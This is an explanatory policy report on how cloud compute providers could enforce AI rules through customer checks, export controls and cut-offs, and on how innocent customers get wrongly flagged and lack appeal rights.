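# Wrongful cut-offs and appeal rights when cloud providers enforce AI rules

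## How cloud providers could enforce AI rules

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, often tens of thousands at once, and many rent those chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed that cloud companies help enforce AI rules by identifying their customers, tracking how much computing power each one uses, and cutting off customers who break the rules or are excluded by them. Any such system will sometimes cut off a customer who has done nothing wrong. Whether people should accept it depends a good deal on how often that happens and what the customer can do afterwards.

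In a hypothetical case, a company of forty people is using 500 chips to train a model to read chest X-rays. It rents the chips from a neocloud, a firm whose business is renting out AI computing capacity. One night the neocloud's screening software compares its customers' shareholders with a list of banned companies and flags a fund that owns 30% of the X-ray company. The fund has almost the same name as a subsidiary of a firm that the US government has blacklisted, but the two are unrelated. The software automatically suspends the account, which stops the training run. In the morning the engineers can't access the chips or the half-trained model stored alongside them. The neocloud has emailed the company about a breach of the terms of service without saying which term.

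The company is made up, but most of the details are real. A "banned owner" is a company like Megaspeed, a cloud firm that the US government blacklisted in November 2026. Megaspeed now needs Commerce Department approval for US exports and will probably not get it, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Owners further up the chain matter too. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule from November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

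Some chip sellers have gone further than the government. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relayed a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips will not supply a neocloud at all if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. A neocloud that could lose its supply over one customer has a reason to suspend that customer before investigating. Abrupt suspensions happen, though not necessarily because of who owns the customer. Railway, a software-hosting company, accused Google Cloud of wrongly suspending its account without warning and causing a major outage, according to Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*.

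The X-ray company is a false positive, meaning a customer that a check flags or a provider cuts off even though the rule does not target it or what it did. A false negative is a customer that the rule does target but the check misses. Reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. If the neocloud's software had required an exact name match, it would not have flagged the X-ray company, but it would also have missed a real subsidiary that had changed one word of its name.

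### Compute and why developers rent it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers usually measure it by counting operations, which are single additions or multiplications of two numbers. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) report in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute used for leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, and they attribute much of AI's recent progress to that growth. In many areas of AI, researchers have found that a model's performance on its training task, such as predicting the next word, improves predictably as training compute increases.

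Egan and Heim (2023) observed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that most developers cannot practically build and maintain data centres on this scale. They rent computing power instead. The customer's engineers work over the internet, the chips stay in the provider's building, and the provider bills by the hour. A compute provider is any company that gives others access to large amounts of compute, usually in this way. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best known, and the neoclouds compete with them. Heim and colleagues noted that by early 2024 almost every start-up working on advanced AI had a partnership with one of the big American providers. These start-ups included France's Mistral, which had presented itself as a European champion.

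This dependence makes the provider a convenient place to enforce rules. A chip is a physical object that a provider can give to one customer and withhold from another, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Tens of thousands of chips and the electricity they draw are hard to hide, and providers can measure their use quite precisely. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has gaps. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A compute rule strict enough to catch small, dangerous models would therefore also catch many harmless ones of the same size. Cloud providers also can't cut off a developer that owns its data centres.

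### Know-your-customer checks, borrowed from banking

Businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Banks have done this for decades. US law requires them to identify each customer and the people behind it, examine riskier customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

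Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in 2023 for checks of this sort in AI development, and Egan and Heim developed the idea into a scheme for compute providers. They started from a gap in US export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the cloud. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on such rentals, which they thought would cost American providers business and push China towards its own technology. Renting, they argued, gives a government finer control than selling does. A seller cannot take back an exported chip or decide what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider keeps the chip, sees how much each customer uses it, and can suspend access at any time. This control is the scheme's main attraction, but it also makes the X-ray case possible, because a provider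 can cut off a harmless customer as quickly as a dangerous one.

The checks would apply only above a threshold of total compute. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time, and reviewing the threshold regularly, since better algorithms get the same result from less compute. A provider can apply the threshold without looking at a customer's code or data. It already bills by the chip-hour, and it can convert chip-hours into operations by multiplying them by the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice.

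*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. If the X-ray company ran 500 similar chips for a month, it would use 15,000 chip-days, about one part in 360. The original scheme would therefore not have affected it, and Egan and Heim expected to affect only a small number of customers. The chip sellers' condition of November 2026 has no such minimum and covers any capacity that a Chinese company rents. A neocloud that has to meet it must presumably screen its small customers as well as its large ones.

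Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the checks can start before the customer reaches it. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The checks closely follow those used in banking. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, as well as the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. The US definition of a beneficial owner is any person who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider would compare this information with government registries and ask, in broad terms, what the compute is for.

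Providers would monitor customers for as long as they use the service. A provider would review a customer again if it said it would run a finished model but its usage looks like the training of a new one, or if it buys far more computing power than its stated project needs. Providers would report to the government any customer that fits an official "high-risk" profile, which could include strong links to certain countries. The government could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access.

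Egan and Heim wanted penalties to back the scheme, so that it would not repeat the early years of the banking rules. The penalties were meant for providers that deliberately neglect their duties, so an honest oversight might well go unpunished. But the proposal does not penalise a provider for cutting off the wrong customer, so any pressure it creates is towards refusing more customers. Egan and Heim do not discuss appeals, or customers whom a provider flags by mistake. They would have providers keep records of whom they refuse, which an innocent customer might find very useful, but the purposes they give for the records are investigations and proof of compliance.

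### Four roles and a range of sanctions

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Egan, Tim Fist and five others, covers more than customer checks. It treats the compute provider as an intermediary between a regulator and AI companies. The paper compares the provider to an airline, which keeps records on passengers, verifies their identities and stops some from boarding. It gives the provider four roles.

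Securing means using guards, locks and firewalls to keep thieves away from a customer's valuable model. Record keeping means storing information about customers and their usage, much of which providers already hold for billing, and giving it to the authorities where the law requires. Verifying means checking that a customer is who it claims to be and that the work on the chips matches what it declared. Providers do this partly through workload classification, which means inferring the kind of computation from billing, power or network data. Enforcing means limiting or withdrawing a customer's access.

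Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement separate. A provider may have to act on information it did not verify, such as intelligence from a law enforcement agency, and a violation it detects may lead to a consequence other than losing compute. The separation makes sense for a regulator, but it could be awkward for a customer who wants to contest a decision, because the company that closed the account may not know the reason.

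Sanctions range from mild to severe. At the mild end, a provider withholds the chips for a very large training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. In the meantime, it can slow the customer's access or limit certain workloads. It can also reduce the customer's share of chips, turn off the one workload that causes concern, or impose a fine. At the severe end, it ends all access and reports the customer to the authorities. This report uses "cut-off" for any suspension or termination of a customer's access and "restriction" for the lesser steps. Some restrictions could come before anyone has established a violation. Heim and colleagues, for example, would let a provider limit a workload that raises red flags while the investigation continues.

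The choice of sanction matters a great deal when a provider flags a customer by mistake. If the provider had only restricted the X-ray company's computing power, the company might have trained at half speed for two days while someone phoned the fund. But closing an account, the harsher measure, is technically easier. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already close accounts routinely, whereas in 2024 they could not act against one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which they generally promise not to do. A provider can still switch off a block of chips without knowing what runs on them, but it cannot target the shutdown precisely.

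Providers can also act without a government order. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers write conditions on safe AI development into their own terms of service and enforce them. One private company would then write the rule, decide whether the customer has broken it and carry out the penalty.

Heim and colleagues say little about mistakes. They warn that even a 5% false positive rate in workload classification may be too high, given what could follow from reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They mention remedies only in a sentence about the wider regulatory scheme, which lists "a process for appeal and corrective action" after developer licences, risk assessments and the monitoring of deployed models. They don't say who would hear the appeal, how quickly, or whether the customer would keep its chips in the meantime. They also list the work still to do before providers can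 enforce rules: settling when developers may use compute at a given scale, setting up channels between providers and regulators, and dividing authority between government and industry. The list doesn't include a channel for customers. However, they offer their proposal as a concept for debate and say plainly that it is not a finished policy blueprint.

An appeal is a request to reconsider a decision, made to someone who can reverse it. For the X-ray company, that would be a person who can compare the two funds' registration papers and turn the chips back on. Legitimacy is a broader idea, and means that the people subject to an enforcement system have good reason to accept its decisions, including those that go against them. Enforcement can be legal without being legitimate. The neocloud's contract may well allow it to close an account on mere suspicion, but the X-ray company could still fairly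 object to a system that stopped its work by mistake and gave it nobody to appeal to.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, an essay by Heim and colleagues, calls for procedural safeguards, including judicial review, in which a court examines whether officials acted lawfully. Such review could help a customer if the Commerce Department had ordered the provider to drop them. It is much less clear that it would help if a neocloud had acted on its own software and terms of service.

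## What current rules and proposals require providers to check

The law can make four kinds of demand on a compute provider. A duty to identify requires the provider to find out who a customer is and keep a record. A duty to report requires it to tell the government about certain customers or uses. A duty to refuse forbids it to serve certain customers without permission. Finally, the government may have the power to order a cut-off, which forces a provider to drop a particular customer. If a provider misreads the X-ray company's ownership, the company has to send in more documents under a duty to identify, but loses access to its chips under a duty to refuse.

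Early American proposals relied mostly on identifying and reporting. The most important rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is closer to a duty to refuse. It took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau (BIS) administers US export controls for the Commerce Department, but *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Providers may therefore find it harder than usual to guess how BIS will interpret the rule's terms.

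### From shipping chips to renting them

Until November, US export controls covered the shipment of a chip but generally not its use over the internet. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to January 2009, when BIS concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. Egan and Heim started from this gap. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, describes how Chinese companies reportedly turned to data centres in South-east Asia, many of them in the Malaysian state of Johor.

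Meanwhile, BIS was starting to consider a buyer's ownership as well as its location. In November 2023 it began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or certain other countries, even if the chips were going somewhere else. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, later moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme, and Morrison Foerster note that this left companies unsure which parts of the older policy still applied.

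On 31 May 2026, BIS said that the headquarters requirement had been in force all along, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). Some data centres might therefore be running chips that were sent to them without the required licence. BIS told them they could keep using those chips until further notice. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) adds that this reprieve covered only bona fide operators who were otherwise following the rules. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig thinks may signal tougher enforcement.

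A wrongly flagged customer would want a similar reprieve, so it could keep working while someone settles the legal position. But BIS gave this reprieve to data centre operators, and an operator that keeps its chips can still remove a customer.

### What the November rule requires

The new provision, 15 CFR 744.24, still regulates chips. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

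Group D:5 is the US list of countries under arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the obvious target, but the group had 22 members as of January 2025, including Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon and Somalia, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The headquarters test applies equally to a hospital software firm in Beirut and a military contractor in Beijing, although BIS could distinguish between them when it considers a licence.

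The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre begins to serve such companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. A provider can therefore fall under the rule because its customers have changed. If a Chinese group bought one of its tenants, for example, the provider could presumably cross the threshold without renting out any more chips. Foreign server makers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

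The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which the government can infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore gains nothing by declining to ask who owns its customers. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rule goes further for exporters, presuming that they know of a forbidden use when a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership. This presumption would apply even if the data centre honestly could not trace one of its investors.

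To comply, chip exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. That is much broader than the test for needing a licence. Suppose the fund that owns 30% of the X-ray company really were Chinese. The provider ought to find the stake. But a 30% shareholder would not ordinarily be the company's ultimate parent, so if the company had its headquarters in, say, Denmark, the provider would not need a licence under this rule to serve it. The provider must then correctly decide that the stake doesn't matter, and some providers will find it easier to turn the customer away. Tracing owners is also prone to error.

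### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. TPP is a rating of a chip's speed. It multiplies the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's figures lead to the same place, since they treat a TPP of 790,000,000 as roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold in chips is then:

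12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The number falls as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, is rated at about 36,000, so around 330 reach the threshold.

A threshold of 760 chips is low for a data centre that rents to AI developers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers it so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. It is also far below the level Egan and Heim had in mind for their customer checks. At the speed Heim and colleagues assumed, 760 H100s would need more than 19 years for a training run of 10^26 operations. This comparison is a little unfair to BIS, whose stated concerns include running advanced models as well as training them. Still, TPP measures capacity regardless of how long it is used, so a customer that needs 800 chips for a week counts the same as one that needs them for a year.

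According to Faisal, the "aggregate" covers a whole site, so a mistake about one customer could lead a provider to cut off another. For example, the neocloud might have two customers in one building. The X-ray company rents 500 H100s, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million, and a small translation company with a Chinese parent rents 300, with 4.7 million. Only the translation company's chips count, so the site is well below the threshold and the neocloud can serve both customers without a licence. If the screening software wrongly records the X-ray company as Chinese-owned, the site's total becomes 12.6 million, and the neocloud believes it has to apply for a licence or remove a customer. It might well remove the translation company because its Chinese parent is not in doubt, even though serving it was lawful throughout.

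Linked data centres make this more likely. The rule adds facilities together if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Much of how cloud companies work fits this description, since their service includes moving a customer's job to wherever chips are free. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would add them together, and to consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. A provider that followed this advice would sort its tenants by their parent companies' addresses. A tenant in the wrong group might keep its service but have fewer chips to draw on.

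### The exemption for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS excludes these systems because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. A provider could therefore rent thousands of chips in Johor to a Chinese shopping company for ranking products without a licence, but would need one if the company used the chips to train a chatbot.

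This exemption protects a large amount of lawful business, but it requires the provider to know what the customer is doing, as well as where it is headquartered and who its parent company is. The same chips can run both exempt and non-exempt work, so the provider has to either accept the customer's declared purpose or rely on workload classification. With classification, a customer whose recommender system looks like a language model in the power data could wrongly lose the exemption.

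### Deadlines, penalties and appeals

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which lets an agency bring a regulation into force before taking comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator that thinks the threshold is too low, or the definition of linked data centres too wide, has no assurance that BIS will respond before the licence deadline, about four weeks after comments close.

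That threat is vague, but the general penalties for export violations are specific. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil penalty of more than $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. For a neocloud, the worst outcome might be losing the right to receive American chips. Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and possible responses include import restrictions and tighter licensing for the whole country. Morrison Foerster add that the rule contains contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which gives providers another reason for caution. Export law has no comparable penalty for refusing a customer who was entitled to the service.

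Existing appeal rights belong mainly to licence applicants. Under the general export regulations, BIS must tell an applicant that it intends to deny a licence, explain why as far as national security allows, and give the applicant 20 days to respond. After a denial, the applicant has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department, though courts can review the result only narrowly. The November rule amends ten parts of the export regulations but not Part 756, which sets out the procedure for appealing administrative actions by BIS. When a neocloud closes an account because of its own reading of a shareholder register, BIS has taken no action, so the X-ray company cannot appeal under Part 756.

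### Lawful business that lenders and operators have already delayed

The rule had been in force for less than three weeks at the start of December 2026, so there is little evidence of its effects. The available evidence directly concerns compute providers, but most of it comes from their lenders.

Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report of 25 November, describes four loans to Asian data centre companies, together worth $7.8 billion, that face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Reportedly, no lender had cancelled a deal. The largest is a $6.6 billion loan that Bridge Data Centres wants for Malaysian facilities whose users include the Chinese company ByteDance. One bank declined to join a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data centre serves Alibaba "and other customers". Several banks were reassessing a $480 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that gets business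 from ByteDance. Bloomberg had reported on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that this loan was frozen.

Citigroup and JPMorgan included a clause in the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it fails to comply. A provider under such a clause has to weigh the rent from one doubtful tenant against the risk of losing its financing. Even a small chance that the tenant falls under the rule could be enough for the provider to refuse or cut off the tenant, whatever the tenant's documents show.

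People in the business expect more caution. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that money had become "more selective" and that projects which depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. An unnamed source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian data centre project, guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never materialise. Other sources told Mustaffa that the exposure varies, partly because Malaysian data centres also host social media and e-commerce services. The rating agency S&P expects rents to come under pressure and operators to lose customers, according to *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026), a report on the Johor data centres in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Faisal cites S&P's view that operators and lenders would probably stay cautious even if the United States reversed the rule immediately.

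Some of this caution is reasonable, because a data centre that serves ByteDance above the threshold needs a licence, and a bank may wait to see whether it gets one. But a lender that avoids every project with Chinese customers also penalises those that are below the threshold, run recommender systems or would have received a licence. This looks like the beginning of de-risking, in which companies drop whole groups of lawful customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. None of these loan reports shows a data centre switching off a lawful tenant, and it is too early to know how often that will happen.

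Malaysia's response to the Megaspeed blacklisting comes closer to an actual cut-off. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that the authorities were advising operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to Megaspeed and six related companies. The government presented this as advice, but it is almost a power to order a cut-off. A list of seven names is easier to apply than a test of ultimate parentage, and it makes confusing one company with another less likely. But Megaspeed is itself a cloud company, so if data centres stop hosting it, any customers who rent computing power from it there will lose that power too, even if nobody suspects them of anything.

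### Customers of data centres inside the United States

The November rule is broad, but it appears to leave out chips that American providers buy and install in the United States, which are a large part of the market. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, all of which involve a chip that is outside the United States or leaving it. BIS's summary also describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. Earlier proposals would have covered American providers, mostly through duties to identify and report.

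Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on his last full day in office in January 2021, responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers to launch attacks. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department combined both requirements in its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

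The proposal would have required every US provider of cloud infrastructure to have a written programme for identifying its foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make its foreign resellers do the same. It defined a beneficial owner as Egan and Heim had, with the same 25% test. The checks applied at any level of computing power, so a foreign student renting one small server would have gone through them. The duty to report was narrower and applied to training runs for the largest models. Commerce could also have prohibited or restricted accounts for particular foreign persons, or for a whole foreign jurisdiction, if it found a pattern of malicious use. Violations would have carried the penalties of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which for wilful offences are as severe as those for export crimes.

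The proposal addressed mistakes more fully than most of its successors. It required a provider's programme to set out when the provider would refuse to open an account, on what terms a customer could use the service while the provider was still trying to verify its identity, when the provider would close the account if verification failed, and what redress was available to customers it could not verify. That would have given the X-ray company something like interim relief, though each provider would have decided how generous to be. The department had to consider the effect on legitimate business before ordering a cut-off, but this gave individual customers no right to be heard.

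The department had not finished the regulation when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the duty to report AI training. Trump left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still had a basis.

A duty to identify customers has since returned in a narrower form, as a licence condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed US policy in January 2026 so that applications to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China are now considered case by case. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that recipients have to screen the people who use the chips remotely. A Chinese buyer may therefore be able to import the chips but have to check its own remote customers on behalf of the US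 government.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, took a different approach and applied regardless of the customer's nationality. Besides placing duties on AI developers, it covered anyone who operated a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision used. When a customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest models, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

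The bill also required operators to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the resources a customer was using to train or run models. It did not list the circumstances for a shutdown, and it gave the customer no right to notice, reasons or an appeal. Operators faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and more for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with the cluster duties.

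The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would broaden BIS's power by amending the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then directly regulate a foreign person's remote access to a controlled chip, wherever the chip is. For example, it could require a licence before a provider in Virginia rents a controlled chip to a customer in Shanghai. The bill leaves BIS to decide later which customers providers must refuse, above what amount of computing power, and whether a customer should hear the reasons before losing access.

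## The ways a customer can be wrongly flagged

To apply any of these rules, a provider has to check a customer for signals of the rule's target. The target might be companies whose ultimate parent is in China, or training runs above a certain size, and the signal might be a shareholder's name or a pattern in the electricity the chips draw. A flag on a customer outside the target is a false positive even when the signal is accurate. For example, a provider might flag an entirely Danish company because one of its engineers really did log in from Shanghai while on holiday.

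Flags and cut-offs should be counted separately. If a provider flags a customer, asks it one question and clears it the same afternoon, the flag was a false positive, but the customer was not cut off. Most published error rates are for automatic flags, before any person has looked at the case.

### Four kinds of mistake

A provider can misidentify a person. Its software might confuse a director with someone of the same name on a sanctions list, a familiar problem in banking, or fail to match a genuine customer to the photo on her driving licence.

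It can also identify the customer correctly and get the owner wrong, as happened to the X-ray company. Arithmetic causes trouble here as well as names. The 25% test in Egan and Heim's scheme also counts shares that someone owns or controls indirectly. Suppose a fund owns 40% of a start-up, and an investor in Beijing owns 60% of the fund. Multiplying the two gives the investor's indirect share of the start-up:

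0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%

If the investor runs the fund, he controls the whole 40% and counts as a beneficial owner. If a manager in London makes all the fund's decisions, the investor has only his 24%, and software that assigns him 40% flags the start-up wrongly. The shareholder register may look the same in both cases.

A provider makes a mistake about the workload when it identifies the customer correctly but takes permitted computing for a regulated training run. The customer might be running a chatbot, rendering a film or simulating a protein.

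When an account is hijacked, the provider can correctly detect prohibited activity but blame the wrong party. For example, a thief might steal an engineer's password and use her company's account to train a prohibited model. The provider should freeze the account quickly, but it would be wrong to treat the company as the offender by closing the account permanently or reporting the company to the government. Heim and colleagues note that providers typically record where users sign in from and on what kind of device. Those records could help the company show that someone else used the account.

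### Closures that are not false positives

Some customers lose access unfairly even though the provider has the facts right. Suppose the X-ray company really did miss a deadline for renewing its ownership documents, and the neocloud responded by deleting the company's half-trained model. The flag was correct but the penalty was far too harsh, so a milder penalty would have prevented the unfairness and a better check would not.

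In other cases the rule itself is too broad. If a data centre above the threshold has no licence and stops serving a harmless hospital software firm in Beirut, it has applied the November export rule correctly. The firm's complaint is with the US government, which could grant a licence or narrow the rule.

De-risking differs from both because the provider drops a whole group of customers without judging any of them individually. For example, a neocloud might earn $3,000 a year in profit from each small customer with a Chinese shareholder, while a lawyer charges $5,000 to trace one company's ownership. The neocloud would lose $2,000 in the first year on every customer it checked, even if all of them turned out to be innocent, so it closes all their accounts. A customer can't clear its name by producing a shareholder register, because the neocloud never claimed anything about it that the register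 could disprove.

De-risking also distorts a provider's false positive rate, because the closed accounts are not counted as false positives. A provider could therefore improve that rate by dropping difficult customers instead of reviewing them individually. Anyone using the rate to judge an enforcement system would also need to know how many customers the provider had turned away without review.

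### High-risk signals that innocent customers share

Egan and Heim list signals that the government could use to define a high-risk customer. Nearly all of them also fit some innocent customers. The innocent customers in the right-hand column are invented.

| Signal | An innocent customer who might share it |
|---|---|
| A name on the US sanctions list or the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations | A company with almost the same name |
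| The company or a beneficial owner is based in a country of concern | A London design studio whose co-founder moved back to Chengdu to look after a parent |
| The owners or the board have significant ties to such a country | A medical firm with a retired Chinese surgeon on its board |
| A director or senior manager is affiliated with a research institution there | A company whose chief scientist teaches one course a year in Beijing |
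| Internet addresses there | An engineer visiting family |
| Large data transfers to or from there | A climate group downloading Chinese weather records |
| Unclear sources of money | A start-up whose venture fund keeps its investors' names confidential |
| A home country on the international high-risk list for money laundering, which in August 2023 meant North Korea, Iran and Myanmar | A children's hospital in Yangon |
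| A request for far more computing power than today's leading models need | A customer who typed an extra zero |

Egan and Heim suggest these signals mainly as grounds for reporting a customer to the government, but some could also lead to a customer losing access. They propose requiring providers to get a licence before supplying above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List, and suggest that a customer with unclear funding might have to explain where its money comes from or lose access.

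One harmless fact can trigger several signals. A chief scientist who teaches in Beijing each autumn has a Chinese affiliation, logs in from Chinese addresses and transfers large files to and from China. A scoring system that sums signals would count three warnings, although the second and third add almost no information once the provider knows about the teaching job. Most of the signals depend on foreign ties, so the false positives will fall mainly on people with families, colleagues or past careers in the listed countries.

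The harm a crude signal does depends on how many customers the provider screens. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that fewer than a dozen developers were training models with more than 10^26 operations. A provider could interview all of them, so a crude signal would do little harm, but it could not interview thousands of small customers.

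### Three cases

A start-up in Singapore has no parent company. Its founders own 70% of it and a Chinese venture fund owns 30%. The November rule does not target the start-up, so a provider that cuts it off because it thinks the start-up needs a licence has made a mistake about its ownership.

The answer could be different under a reporting rule like Egan and Heim's. If one person in Beijing controls the fund, that person is a beneficial owner based in a country of concern, so a report saying so would not be a false positive, though the start-up might reasonably object that the rule is too broad. Some Nvidia sellers also now forbid neoclouds from renting to Chinese companies. Unless the sellers define "Chinese company", nobody can tell whether a flag on this start-up is correct.

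In the second case, a university rents 800 AI chips to simulate the climate. The program divides the atmosphere into blocks, gives each chip some of them, and calculates how the weather changes in short time steps. After each step, the chips exchange the values at the edges of their blocks. The simulation could easily show three of the signs that Heim and Egan list for a large training run: heavy and regular communication among many chips, little traffic to the outside world, and no quiet period at night.

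A customer's work might also be mistaken for AI training because of how its power use varies. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this rhythm and warn that it would also respond to other programs that repeat at a similar pace, and to some lawful uses of finished AI models, such as processing documents in bulk.

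If the provider flagged the climate simulation, it would be mistaking the workload for AI training. If the rule covers only training runs above 10^26 operations, the provider could use its billing records to dismiss the flag, because 800 chips would need many years to do that much work. If the threshold were much lower, the provider would have to find out what the university was running.

The third case is a Brazilian researcher spending a term in Nairobi. She connects through a virtual private network (VPN), as many universities recommend for security. The VPN passes her internet traffic through a server in Hong Kong, so the provider sees a Hong Kong address, and its software may wrongly classify her as a customer from Hong Kong.

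The software might instead lock her account because she seems to have moved from São Paulo to Hong Kong overnight, which could mean someone has stolen her password. That is also a false positive, but the check is meant to protect her, and a phone call could settle it. If the provider's terms ban VPNs, the flag is correct, and her objection is that the rule is too broad.

### How often identity checks reject genuine people

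The clearest figures on mistakes about who a person is come from outside cloud computing. The US General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, tested five commercial products on 3,991 people to find out whether remote identity checks would keep people from using government websites. Each participant used a phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, once for each product, in random order. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results.

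The best product rejected 10.5% of these genuine people. Three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. Fatima and colleagues call these errors false negatives because the software failed to confirm a true match, but for a customer who would lose access they are false positives. A rejection could happen at any step, for example because the photo was blurred, the card was misread or the face comparison failed.

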